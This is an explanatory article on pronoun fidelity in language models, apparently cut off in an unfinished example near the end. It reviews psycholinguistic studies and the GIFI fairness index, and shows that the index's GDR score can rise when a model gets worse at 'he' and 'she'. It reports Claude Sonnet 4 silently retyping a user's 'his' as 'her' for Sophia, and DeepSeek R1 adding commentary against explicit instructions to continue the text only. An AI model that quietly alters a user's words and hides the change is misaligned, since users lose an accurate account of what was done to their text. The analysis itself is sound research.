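# When Language Models Change the Pronouns They Are Given

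## Pronouns, names and coherence in English

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to write stories, letters and reports, most of which mention somebody, so a model constantly has to choose third-person pronouns. Often the user's text has already supplied one, either by stating that "Alex uses they/them pronouns" or by calling Alex "they" in passing. In both cases, "they" is Alex's given pronoun. The text a model produces to carry on from a passage is called a continuation. Some continuations use a different pronoun, one that fits the gender a reader would guess from the person's name, title or job. If the model makes that change without telling the user, it has made a silent substitution.

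When a model changes a pronoun it was given, the resulting text usually reads well, which is part of the problem. The way models produce text and some peculiarities of English help explain why it reads well and what has gone wrong.

### How a model continues a text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "His" is normally a single token, while "xe", a newer pronoun, often takes two, as Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, point out. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation $w_1,\dots,w_n$ after a context $c$ is therefore a product:

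$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "her" a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.3 as the next token. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "her" every time, while software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write "his" in about three runs out of ten. A single output is therefore weak evidence of the underlying probabilities. Once "her" is written, it becomes part of the context for every later token, so one substitution tends to lead to more.

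Researchers can read the probabilities directly instead of having the model pick a word. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave models a sentence about a person, such as an athlete, and the start of a second sentence, then recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" where a pronoun was due. In a separate experiment, they let the models write eight more tokens and paid three people to label the gender of whoever appeared. Gautam and colleagues used a variant of the direct method. They filled a blank with each of four pronouns and took the most probable of the four finished sentences as the model's answer.

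Reading off probabilities suits a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Given a passage, a base model continues it the way documents of that kind tend to continue. A chat model starts out as a base model, and its developer then trains it further on instructions with good answers, and usually with reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored replies more probable. When a user types "continue this story", the chat model still predicts one token at a time, but it is now predicting a reply to a request that contains the story. That reply can tidy the story as well as extend it. If training has favoured polished prose, the model may remove a pronoun just because it looks like a typing error.

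Testing a chat model is also messier. Gautam and colleagues had to ask their chat models which pronoun belonged in the blank and then extract it from the answer. They tried ten prompts to show how much the results varied with the wording.

### The pronoun sets

English pronouns change form with their role in the sentence, which grammarians call case. The sets that matter most here are these:

| Set | Subject | Object | Possessive before a noun | Possessive alone | Reflexive |
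|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | she | her | her | hers | herself |
| singular they | they | them | their | theirs | themself, themselves |
| xe | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |

The pronoun sets do not match one to one. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", and "his" corresponds to both "her" and "hers". "They" takes a plural verb even for one person ("Alex is tired", but "they are tired"). A counterfactual test changes one feature of a prompt, such as the pronoun, and compares the outputs. Anyone who builds one has to account for these differences, because a word-for-word swap introduces grammatical errors along with the new pronoun.

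"Xe", like "ze" and "thon", is a neopronoun, a newer third-person singular pronoun. Gautam and colleagues chose "xe" because it was the most popular neopronoun in the Gender Census, a survey of people whose gender falls outside the categories of man and woman. More than three quarters of the respondents used singular "they".

*Beyond She and He*, a 2025 review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, distinguishes three uses of singular "they". The generic use ("someone left their umbrella") and the use that conceals a known person's gender are both centuries old. The third use, for a specific nonbinary person, is recent, and Ye and Arnold (2026) call it "personal *they*" in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*. Speakers differ in how far they accept it. In survey work that Arnold, Venkatesh and Vig (2024) summarise in *Gender Competition in the Production of Nonbinary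 'They'*, respondents fell into three clusters, and only the most innovative accepted "they" for someone introduced as "my sister" or "Sophia".

### What a mismatched pronoun disturbs

German marks nouns and their articles as masculine, feminine or neuter. English has no grammatical gender of this kind, so "surgeon" and "teacher" are neither masculine nor feminine. A few nouns, such as "woman" and "actress", include gender in their meaning. Names are tied to gender more loosely. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations* (Morris, Snedeker and Prasad, 2026) describes the link between "Sally" and women as a strong social convention that has exceptions and that a reader can revise without breaking any rule of grammar. The linguist Kirby Conrod goes further in *Variation in English gendered pronouns*, arguing that English pronouns now work much more like honorifics, the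 forms of address that mark how a speaker regards someone, than like a grammatical gender system.

On either view, "Sophia opened his book" breaks no rule of syntax. It may still sound wrong, and "sounds wrong" covers three different things.

Whether a sentence is grammatical depends on its form. "Sophia opened he book" is ungrammatical no matter who the people are, because it uses a subject pronoun where a possessive is needed.

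Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person. In "Sophia opened his book", "his" can grammatically refer either to Sophia, in which case "Sophia" is its antecedent, or to a man the passage has not yet introduced.

Local coherence is how easily neighbouring words and sentences fit together for a reader. Bartl and colleagues give a two-sentence example in which referees watch a match in the rain and most of the men then wear shorts because of the good weather. Both sentences are grammatical and it is fairly clear who the men are, but the rain in the first does not fit with the good weather in the second.

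When "his" follows "Sophia", it upsets the reader's expectation about who is meant. A reader who takes Sophia for a woman has to look for a man the pronoun could refer to, revise the guess about Sophia, or suspect a typo. Changing "his" to "her" makes the text locally coherent, but it removes the only information the writer gave about how to refer to Sophia.

### How people read a clash

Psychologists have measured this disturbance in people, often with electrodes on the scalp. The voltage after a critical word, averaged over many sentences, shows characteristic swings. Researchers associate a late positive swing, the P600, with grammatical errors and the effort to repair them. An earlier negative swing, the N400, tends to follow words that are hard to predict. A sustained negative shift at the front of the head, the Nref, is associated with trouble working out who a pronoun refers to.

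The closest human counterpart to the Sophia sentence comes from *Singular they in transition* (Chen, Leventhal and colleagues, 2021). Its 78 participants were undergraduates at an institution that teaches all new students about preferred pronouns and nonbinary identities. They read 120 items such as "Lillian had just gotten back from vacation, so he felt exhausted". Other versions used "she" or "they", and a plural control used "Lillian and Paul … they". The researchers had told the students in advance that the sentences would refer to named people by their preferred pronouns. "He" after "Lillian" still produced a larger P600 than "she", along with an Nref-like frontal negativity. Singular "they" produced a P600 but little or no reliable Nref. So the students found "they" effortful after a single name, but they seem to have linked it to Lillian without great trouble. They had more trouble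 linking "he" to Lillian, even though the instruction should have removed any doubt about the referent.

The experiment detected no difference in brain responses between the 26 students who approved of singular "they" with names and the 44 who rejected it. *Processing difficulty with nonbinary they* (Chen, Leventhal and colleagues, 2022) reported preliminary data from 31 people in which the strength of a name's association with one gender did not affect the P600 to "they" either. This hints that "they" may be difficult more because a plural-looking word refers to one person than because of gender.

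Morris and colleagues got a different result for names. They recruited 45 people who scored high on familiarity with nonbinary people, 23 of whom were nonbinary, and played them recorded sentences with reflexives, such as "Mary decided to treat himself to sushi". A reflexive has to refer back within its clause, so listeners could not take "himself" to mean some unmentioned man. After phrases like "every woman", "himself" produced a large P600, averaging 1.75 microvolts against 0.26 for "herself" and 0.56 for "themselves". After names, there was no reliable P600 difference. In the earlier window, 300 to 500 milliseconds after the reflexive became recognisable, the averages after names were −0.26 for the clashing form, 0.40 for "themselves" and 0.86 for the matching form, with lower values meaning a stronger negative response. Morris and colleagues interpret this ordering as a scale of predictability,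 with "Mary … himself" unexpected but not ungrammatical. They treat the analysis of the earlier window as descriptive because they had not planned it.

Differences between the tasks may help explain why a P600 appeared after names in Chen's experiment but not in Morris's. Chen's students had to report after every trial which gender they associated with the name, which kept their attention on gender, while Morris's listeners answered only occasional comprehension questions. Morris and colleagues also suggest that people with their participants' experience may associate names with gender less strongly. Moreover, a P600 does not necessarily mean that a sentence is ungrammatical, since well-formed sentences like "The nurse prepared himself for the procedure" often produce a similar response. Chen's result is therefore compatible with the view that "Lillian … he" is grammatical, though in both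 experiments the clash took some effort to process.

Readers can also take a mismatching ordinary pronoun to refer to someone the text has not mentioned. In *Who's he?*, Mante Nieuwland found that people who were not judging acceptability were more likely to do this than to treat the pronoun as a grammatical mistake.

Occupations produce a similar effect without any name. Reali, Esaulova and colleagues (2015), in *Role descriptions induce gender mismatch effects in eye movements during reading*, tracked the eyes of 31 students at the University of Sussex as they read 36 short texts. Each text described the occupation of someone identified only by initials ("K. P. sells flowers, makes up bouquets in a shop"), then used "he" or "she". After typically female occupations, readers spent 427 milliseconds on the words just past the pronoun when it was "he" and 380 when it was "she". After typically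 male occupations, the pronoun made no reliable difference (363 for "he", 355 for "she"). The sample is small and the researchers examined many measures, so this difference between female and male occupations deserves some caution. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* describes an earlier experiment by Duffy and Keir that found the same basic slowdown when readers reached "himself" in a sentence about a babysitter.

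Reading times for singular "they" broadly agree with the brain recordings. *Processing singular "they" is harder than plural "they"* (Mansoor, Shenkar and colleagues, 2022) used a maze task, where readers build a sentence by choosing each next word over a wrong one. Readers had the most difficulty with "he" or "she" that clashed with the name, less with singular "they", and least with plural "they". Recent experience also affects how people interpret "they". Ye and Arnold told all 81 students in their study that a character called Alex used they/them pronouns, then played them stories such as one in which Will gives Alex some water and "they put down the batons". Students who had been hearing "they" for Alex alone interpreted it as singular 53% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had been hearing it for two people.

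People also make pronoun errors when they speak. Arnold, Venkatesh and Vig taught students the pronouns of a few cartoon characters, checked that the students remembered them, and had them tell stories from pictures. The students still made gender errors on about 9% of trials. Using the right pronouns therefore takes people some practice, which explains a model's errors but does not make them harmless.

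### Where a pronoun comes from, and whose it is

A writer or a model can get a person's pronoun in three ways. The text may declare it, as in "Alex uses they/them pronouns". It may use it without comment, as in the sentence by Gautam and colleagues about an accountant who had eaten a big meal "so her stomach was full". If the text does neither, the writer or model has to infer the pronoun from a name, a title, a job or some other cue. Declared and used pronouns are both given pronouns, but a declaration is stronger evidence because it leaves almost no room for misreading. A pronoun in use could be a typo or refer to somebody else in the scene, and how likely that is depends on the sentence. Pronoun fidelity means reusing a person's given pronoun in later references to that person, whether the text declared it or only used it.

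In *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*, Jacobs and Grobol (2025) describe a speaker as having prior expectations about pronouns, built up from everything the speaker has heard. They note that rigid expectations can override the pronoun a person has chosen, and propose a system that would attach pronoun probabilities directly to the individual instead of inferring them from characteristics such as appearance. Current language models learn from which words occur together, so a person's name influences the choice of pronoun from the start.

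In most tests, the pronoun belongs to an invented third person in the prompt, so a user profile that lists "she/her" is irrelevant. A model addresses its user as "you", which carries no gender. The user's own third-person pronouns matter only when the model writes about the user, for instance in a biography or a reference letter.

Misgendering means referring to someone with gendered language that does not match their gender identity. Its effects range from embarrassment to distress, particularly for transgender people. The people invented for tests have no gender identity, so tests usually measure misgendering as departure from the given pronoun. Using "they" for a person introduced with "she" can therefore count as an error, even though "they" is gender-neutral. Repeating the person's name avoids this error. Arnold, Venkatesh and Vig cite an analysis of 27 published articles about nonbinary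 people, in which the writers used pronouns less often for them than for people who go by "he" or "she", and note that using a name does not cause offence.

Gendering is a separate matter. It means adding a gendered word for someone whose gender the text leaves open. If the prompt is only "The accountant closed the ledger" and the model continues with "Then she went home," it has gendered the accountant. This doesn't contradict the prompt, because the prompt gave no pronoun for the accountant.

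## One sentence about Sophia, two models

The clearest published example of a silent substitution involves a fictional children's author called Sophia. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 language models seven kinds of test, from pronoun use to arithmetic, and averaged the results into one fairness score. In the pronoun test, the models had to continue from a sentence that already contained a person's pronoun. One sentence paired "Sophia" with "his". Claude Sonnet 4 changed the pronoun without comment, while DeepSeek R1 discussed it.

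### What the two models wrote

Shan and colleagues don't print the full prompt, but it is easy to reconstruct from Claude's reply. The prompt introduced Sophia as an author of children's fantasy, best known for "his book", mentioned the book's awards, and broke off after the word "and". Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, should have continued from there. Instead it repeated the whole sentence, changing "his book" to "her book", before adding "she continues to captivate young readers". The rest of the reply describes Sophia's magical worlds and their brave young heroes.

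The model changed the user's "his" to "her", then used "she" in its continuation, where the given pronoun called for "he". If it had only used "she", the user's "his" would have remained a few words earlier, and a reader would have noticed the clash. Retyping the first half with "her" removed the clash from the reply and probably also made "she" more likely.

Shan and colleagues describe this as an effort to keep the sentence grammatical and coherent, given the gender the name suggests. They are right only about coherence, since "Sophia … his" breaks no rule of syntax. They also write that Claude "often" made such corrections, but they give no rate and print no other example.

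DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. When it received the phrase about Sophia and "his book", it generated text about the mismatch between the name and the pronoun instead of continuing the sentence, and tried to correct or explain the input. The researchers told it, "Do not explain, reflect, or analyze the sentence. Simply generate a continuation." They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero, gave it worked examples, and worded the instructions more sternly. None of this reliably stopped the commentary, and they left R1 out of their main comparison.

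The same thing happened with arithmetic. In one problem, Jack buys three books a month at $20 each and sells them back at the end of the year for $500, and the model has to work out how much money he lost ($220). The version R1 received used the neopronoun "vi", so its second sentence began "vi sells vir back". R1 wrote at length about whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typo.

Shan and colleagues treat this as overthinking, but the prompt is partly at fault. "Vir" is the object form of "vi", so the sentence literally means "he sells him back". Jack is selling books, so the word should have been "them", and the procedure that swapped the pronouns seems to have replaced this one by mistake. The first sentence also kept Jack's name, and nothing establishes that "vi" is Jack. A careful human reader might well ask the same question.

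The test settings may have contributed too. The researchers report a limit of 200 tokens for all models, which a model that reasons first could use up before it reached the continuation. They also had to drop Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two more models that reason before answering, because these kept returning empty responses, as one would expect if the limit was cutting them off. This is a guess, since the researchers don't discuss it. They also don't separate R1's reasoning from its final reply, so it is hard to know how much of the reasoning an ordinary user would have seen. R1 did fine on the arithmetic test, with a mean accuracy of 84%, once a template gave it separate places for its reasoning and its answer.

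### The test behind the example

The prompts come from TANGO, an earlier dataset for measuring misgendering. Shan and colleagues took 200 of its sentences, 50 for each of four kinds of antecedent: feminine names, masculine names, names with no strong gender association, and descriptions such as "the janitor at my school". They only took sentences that used "he", which is how a Sophia came to have "his book". They then rewrote every sentence in 11 pronoun sets: he, she, they, and eight neopronoun sets (thon, e, ae, co, vi, xe, ey and ze). That makes 2,200 prompts. (Another passage of the paper mentions 1,400 selected prompts, but 200 times 11 is the only calculation that gives the reported total.)

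Unlike the Sophia sentence, the great majority of these prompts involve neopronouns. Only 50 pair a feminine name with "he" and another 50 pair a masculine name with "she", which together make up less than 5% of the test.

Each prompt ended in "and" to signal that more text should follow. The researchers set the temperature to 0.95, which leaves the model's probabilities nearly unchanged, and excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability. They ran the test four times to see how much the results varied.

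Commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o also got an extra instruction to continue writing. The paper doesn't give its wording, which could matter a lot for the Sophia case. A chat model told to "complete this sentence" might reasonably return the whole sentence, including the part it was given, but if it was told to write "only the words that come next", retyping that part would be a mistake. Neither instruction would require the model to change "his" to "her".

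The researchers sorted the replies into three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the prompt contained | Model | Part of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A janitor who gained fame for "aer debut novel" | Vicuna | "I really enjoy aer writing style" |
| Replacement | Sophia, who gained fame for "vis debut novel" | GPT-2 | "she found herself invited to literary festivals" |
| Omission | An auditor who will read a book "by emself" | GPT-4o | "The auditor will provide feedback independently" |

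A reply is correct if its pronoun belongs to the set in the prompt, and a replacement if it belongs to a different set. An omission is supposed to be a reply with no pronoun where the syntax calls for one. GPT-4o's reply doesn't fit that definition very well, because it is a complete sentence with no pronoun missing. The paper's own list gives "emself" as the reflexive of both "e" and "ey", so the prompt didn't show which of the two the auditor used, and avoiding a pronoun was arguably the best option. No category covers a reply like R1's, which mentions the problem instead of continuing.

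The researchers single out Claude Sonnet 4 for correcting people's pronouns, but it was also the best at keeping them, with a mean accuracy of 0.75. Accuracy here is roughly the share of pronouns in the output that belong to the prompt's set. GPT-4o scored 0.73, GPT-4 0.65, GPT-2 0.22 and Zephyr 0.19.

Across the models, "he" and "she" gave the best results, followed by "they" and then the neopronouns, on which even the most advanced models rarely passed 0.50. Claude must have been an exception. Even if it had scored a perfect 1.0 on "he", "she" and "they", its mean of 0.75 over 11 pronoun sets would require an average of about 0.66 on the other eight. A general inability to repeat unusual pronouns therefore doesn't explain why it changed Sophia's "his".

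Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored poorly, but because almost half of its outputs contained no pronouns. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding pronouns can be useful, but their test measures whether a model can use them. Their appendix lists Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models with lower omission rates, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of almost half.

When models replaced a neopronoun, they mostly used "he" or "she", depending on the neopronoun. "Ae", "co" and "thon" tended to become "he", especially in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. "Xe" and "ze" tended to become "she", as did "vi" in Zephyr, Llama 2 and Phi-3. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell back on "they" more than any other model, while Claude 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did so moderately often. The researchers attribute the preference for "he" and "she" to how common these pronouns are in training text. That doesn't explain why "thon" tended to become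 "he" while "xe" tended to become "she". Names can't explain the difference either, because every neopronoun appeared with the same 200 sentences.

### Other tests of names that clash with "he"

One printed example and the word "often" are weak evidence about Claude Sonnet 4. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested it and four other models on the same kind of mismatch. They gave each model short texts such as "Abigail was very outgoing. She likes swimming." and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary, based on the pronouns. The researchers counted "male" as correct for "he" and "female" for "she", whatever the name. They combined 20 names with 30 sentence templates, so each figure below rests on 600 prompts.

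| Model (July 2025) | Female name with "he" | Male name with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 91.5% |

Claude scored by far its lowest on female names with "he". It scored 99.8% on gender-neutral names with "he" and 97.7% on female names with neopronouns, so it had trouble only when a female name was paired with "he", as in the Sophia sentence.

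My best guess at an explanation for this pattern is that "he" after a female name could be "she" with a letter missing, whereas "xe" can hardly be an accident.

A model that has learned to correct typing errors might then treat the two cases differently. This is speculation, and it explains "he" better than "his".

Tang and colleagues don't report which wrong answer Claude chose. If it mostly answered "non-binary", it was combining the name with the pronoun rather than ignoring the pronoun. The question was also about gender identity, which pronouns don't settle, and picking a letter from three options is a different task from continuing a story. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the Sophia reply reflects a tendency of this model rather than an unlucky sample.

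Tang and colleagues call Claude's accuracy near-perfect and report 95.6% for mismatched pairs. That average makes the problem hard to see because 10,800 of the 13,200 mismatched prompts use neopronouns, which Claude handled well, and only 600 pair a female name with "he".

Names already influenced pronouns in older models. *MISGENDERED* (2023) reports that accuracy on feminine pronouns was 2.1 times higher with female names than with male ones. But *ProText* (2026) found that models asked to rewrite longer texts misgendered people in fewer than 5% of cases when the text used "he" or "she". No published test seems to have tried names like Sophia with "he" on models newer than mid-2025, so it is an open question whether names still influence pronouns in current models.

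### Why "her" reads better

Claude's version is locally coherent because the name, "her book" and "she continues" all fit together.

Language models reflect this kind of fit in the probabilities they assign to words. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) tested two older models on sentences like "The aunt heard that she had won the lottery" and on versions with "he" in place of "she". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so an unlikely word has high surprisal. In both models, "she" had significantly lower surprisal than "he". By the last word, surprisal no longer differed significantly between the two versions.

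The comparison is imperfect because "aunt" is female by definition and "Sophia" isn't, but it suggests that the difficulty is mostly at the pronoun. Changing that one word is enough to make the sentence read smoothly, and the rest of the sentence is unlikely to reveal the change.

### Three readings of "his"

Whether the change is right depends on why the writer put "his" there. The writer could have meant "her" and made a slip, the book could be a man's, or Sophia could use "he".

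Bayes' rule says how to weigh these readings. Each starts with a prior probability, which is how common that situation is before anyone sees the pronoun. Multiplying the prior by the chance that the situation would produce "his", and dividing by the total for all the readings, gives the probability of the reading once "his" has appeared:

$$P(\text{reading}\mid\text{his})=\frac{P(\text{his}\mid\text{reading})\,P(\text{reading})}{\sum_{r}P(\text{his}\mid r)\,P(r)}$$

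The following frequencies are invented to show how the calculation works. Imagine 10,000 sentences that mention a Sophia and somebody's book. In 9,900, Sophia uses "she" and the book is hers. In 50, Sophia uses "she" and the book belongs to a man. In the other 50, Sophia uses "he" and the book is his. Suppose writers who mean "her" type "his" 1% of the time, and writers who mean "his" always type "his".

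The 9,900 ordinary sentences then produce 99 slips. Adding the 50 sentences about a man's book and the 50 about a Sophia who uses "he" gives 199 sentences with "his". About half of these are slips, about a quarter are about a man's book, and about a quarter are about a Sophia who uses "he", even though such Sophias are very rare in this example.

Small changes to the assumptions move these numbers a long way:

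| Invented situation | Slip | Another man's book | Sophia uses "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip rate of 1% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Careful writer, slip rate of 0.1% | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| Writer who often confuses the two, slip rate of 10% | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| Slip rate of 1%, sentence leaves little room for another man | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| As in the row above, with a second "his" or "he" | 2% | 2% | 96% |

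The fourth row is closest to the actual prompt. In "Sophia opened his book", the book could easily belong to someone else. But an author "best known for his book" is almost certainly known for their own book, so in that row only 1 sentence is about another man's book, down from 50, and the other 49 are counted as being about Sophia's own. A slip is then the most likely reading, but that reading is still wrong a third of the time.

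The last row assumes that slips are independent, so the probability of making the same one twice is 1% times 1%. Real slips may well cluster, especially if the writer regularly confuses the two words. In that case, a second "his" is weaker evidence than the table shows, but it is still some evidence that a model given only one pronoun lacks.

Real slip rates vary this much between groups, at least in speech. *She or He?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of spoken English in which Chinese learners got the gender of pronouns wrong 17.65% of the time, compared with 0.92% for French learners. Another study found a rate of 6.47% among English majors at a Chinese university. Spoken Chinese uses the same word, "ta", for "he", "she" and "it", which helps explain the difference. A model told that it was helping a Chinese learner would have more reason to treat a pronoun as a slip, though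 the rates in typed text may be quite different.

The example also shows how accurate predictions can still lead to the wrong pronoun for some people. In the fourth row, about 150 sentences contain "his", and Sophia uses "she" in 100 of them. Software that always picks the most likely pronoun would write "she" every time. It would be right for two thirds of the sentences, and every error would affect a Sophia who uses "he". The probabilities alone don't determine how much weight those errors deserve.

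In the fairness test itself, "his" could not have been a slip, because the researchers chose sentences with that pronoun on purpose. The models had this information only if the instructions included it.

### What the user can see

A model that treats the pronoun as a possible error can replace it, ask about it, or avoid pronouns. Some of these responses are easier for the user to notice than others.

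| Response | What the reply shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Silent substitution, with the sentence retyped | A smooth passage with "her" and "she" | The original "his", and the fact that the model changed it |
| Silent substitution, continuation only | "She", a few words after the user's own "his" | Whether the model made a decision or an error |
| Open query | The doubt, and the word that caused it | Little, but the user may have to wait for the continuation |
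| Avoidance | A continuation that says "Sophia" or "the author" | Which pronoun the model would have used |

The change is hardest to catch when the model retypes the prompt. The original may still be on the screen, but a user who asked for more text will probably look at the new part, not the old part where the word was changed. If the user pastes the reply over the draft, the original "his" is lost. A writer who had typed "his" by mistake would be glad of the correction, but wouldn't learn of it either.

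An open query lets the user decide, and only the user knows the answer. R1 did this poorly, since it wrote at length and didn't deliver the continuation. The model could instead continue with "he" and add one line saying that it had kept "his" for Sophia, in case that was a typo.

Avoidance leaves the user's words alone and adds no wrong pronoun. In one sentence, as with GPT-4o's auditor, nobody is likely to notice. Over several paragraphs, the repeated name starts to sound stilted, and the user may not realise that the pronoun is the reason. If the user meant "her", avoidance also leaves the slip uncorrected.

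Telling a model to leave the text alone helps, but it may not be enough. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) examines a similar problem in models that read images of documents, which sometimes "correct" the text they should be copying. Adding an explicit order not to fix any words reduced the extra errors on altered text by roughly 30–50%. For one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the extra word error rate on scrambled words fell from 2.04% to 1.07%, but the error rate on unaltered text rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Both tasks require a model to reproduce a word that looks wrong, though copying odd spellings from an image isn't the same as keeping a person's pronoun.

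A better pronoun test would count how often a model openly queries the pronoun separately from how often it silently changes it. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a model reports gaps and overlaps in published grading schemes or quietly repairs them. The model may answer "none" or "several" when the scheme doesn't yield a single grade. One version of the prompt asks it to apply the text exactly as written, and another tells it to act as an experienced grader. The comparison shows whether the role changes the rate of repair. An equivalent test with the Sophia sentence would ask one group of models to continue the text exactly as given and another to act as an experienced editor, then count how often each group keeps "his", changes it, avoids it or asks about it.

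## How corrected pronouns distort a fairness score

Shan and colleagues count changing Sophia's "his" to "her" as an error in their test, but this habit doesn't always lower a model's fairness score. Their pronoun score depends on how similar a model's accuracy is across the pronoun sets, so a model can raise its score by becoming less accurate with "he" and "she". In tests that compare two versions of a prompt, the same habit can hide a bias altogether.

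### The seven parts of the index

Each of the seven scores that the Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index averages runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores should indicate fairer models.

| Part | What the model does | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender diversity recognition (GDR) | Continues a sentence that contains a person's pronoun | Similar accuracy for every pronoun set |
| Sentiment neutrality | Continues a sentence that opens with a pronoun | Equally positive or negative text for every pronoun |
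| Non-toxicity | The same | Equally toxic or harmless text for every pronoun |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same | Similar meaning whichever pronoun the prompt uses |
| Stereotypical association | Continues from a line like "My friend likes running" | An even mix of pronouns |
| Occupational fairness | Continues from a line like "My friend is a doctor" | An even mix of pronouns |
| Performance equality | Solves maths problems | Similar accuracy for every pronoun set |

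Most of these scores measure only how evenly a model treats different pronouns. A model whose text was equally toxic for every pronoun would get a perfect score for non-toxicity. To get a perfect score for stereotypes and occupations, a model would have to use neopronouns as often as "he" or "she", but none of the 22 models ever used a neopronoun that wasn't in the prompt.

GPT-4o had the highest score on the index (0.73) and Vicuna the lowest (0.49). Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on pronouns (0.80) and sentiment (0.83) but only 0.17 on occupations. Its overall score was 0.67, the same as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

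### The pronoun score

If $\mu$ is the mean of a model's accuracies on the 11 pronoun sets and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean, then

$$\text{GDR}=\frac{1}{1+CV},\qquad CV=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

$CV$ is the coefficient of variation, the spread relative to the mean. If all 11 accuracies are equal, $CV$ is 0 and GDR is 1.

Shan and colleagues describe GDR as reflecting both accuracy and consistency, but it divides the standard deviation by the mean, which cancels out the overall level of accuracy. If every accuracy halves, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and GDR stays the same. A model that got each pronoun set right only 10% of the time would score a perfect 1. For their maths test, which uses the same formula, the researchers acknowledge that a model can be equally wrong for everyone. Llama 2 solved only 14% of the maths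 problems but scored 0.81 for performance equality.

Something similar seems to have happened with pronouns. Zephyr had a lower mean accuracy than GPT-2 (0.19 against 0.22) but a much higher GDR (0.40 against 0.27). But GPT-2's two figures don't fit the formula. Eleven accuracies between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.22 can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.22\times0.78}\approx0.41$, so its GDR should be at least 0.35. The two figures may come from different runs.

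### How a correction can raise the score

Take a hypothetical model with an accuracy of 0.95 for "he" and "she", 0.90 for "they", and 0.50 for each of the eight neopronouns. Its mean accuracy is

$$\mu=\frac{2(0.95)+0.90+8(0.50)}{11}=\frac{6.80}{11}\approx0.618$$

The accuracies for "he" and "she" are 0.332 above this mean, "they" is 0.282 above it, and the neopronouns are 0.118 below it. The standard deviation is therefore

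$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2(0.332)^2+(0.282)^2+8(0.118)^2}{11}}\approx0.193$$

That makes $CV$ 0.193/0.618, or about 0.313, and GDR 1/1.313, or about 0.76. (Some software divides by 10 instead of 11 when calculating a standard deviation, which would give 0.75. The paper's formula doesn't specify which to use.)

Now suppose the model starts correcting pronouns that clash with a name, changing "he" to "she" after every feminine name and "she" to "he" after every masculine name. A quarter of the prompts for "he" have feminine names, and the model now gets all of those wrong. If it was equally accurate with every kind of name before, its accuracy for "he" falls to three quarters of 0.95, or about 0.71, and so does its accuracy for "she".

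The mean falls to 6.325/11 = 0.575. The standard deviation falls by a larger proportion, to 0.131, because "he" and "she" are now much closer to the neopronouns. As a result, $CV$ falls to 0.228 and GDR rises to 0.81.

A model with a stronger version of the habit might also override "they" and the neopronouns whenever the name suggests a gender. Half the prompts for each of these sets have a feminine or masculine name, so accuracy halves, to 0.45 for "they" and 0.25 for each neopronoun. This time the score does fall:

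| | No corrections | Corrects "he" and "she" | Also overrides "they" and neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "They" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Each neopronoun | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| $CV$ | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| GDR | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

In general, a small drop in one pronoun's accuracy raises GDR if that accuracy is above $\mu(1+CV^2)$ and lowers GDR if it is below. This follows because $1+CV^2$ equals the mean of the squared accuracies divided by $\mu^2$. In the example, the threshold starts at about 0.68, so GDR improves when the model gets slightly worse at "he", "she" or "they" and declines when it gets slightly worse at a neopronoun. If the accuracies for "he" and "she" kept falling together, GDR would keep rising until both reached about 0.57.

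The effect on the full index is small because pronoun recognition is only one of its seven parts. A rise from 0.76 to 0.81 in the pronoun score adds less than 0.01 to the average, though that could still change the order of nearly tied models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest mean accuracy, so its first place on the pronoun score doesn't depend on this effect. The researchers report accuracy by pronoun and not by type of name, so it is unclear how much the model's corrections raised or lowered that score.

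### When two versions of a prompt converge

*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes a counterfactual fairness test, which a model passes if its response stays the same after the prompt is altered. When the alteration is a new pronoun, a pass is informative only if the model kept that pronoun. If the model changed it back, the researcher is comparing two responses to effectively the same prompt.

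Suppose a company asks a model to continue a performance review that begins "Maria runs the night shift, and her team has met every target." To test for bias, the company also runs a version with "his team". The model calls women "decisive" in 40 of 100 reviews and men in 70 of 100. If the model accepts both pronouns, the test measures a gap of 30 points.

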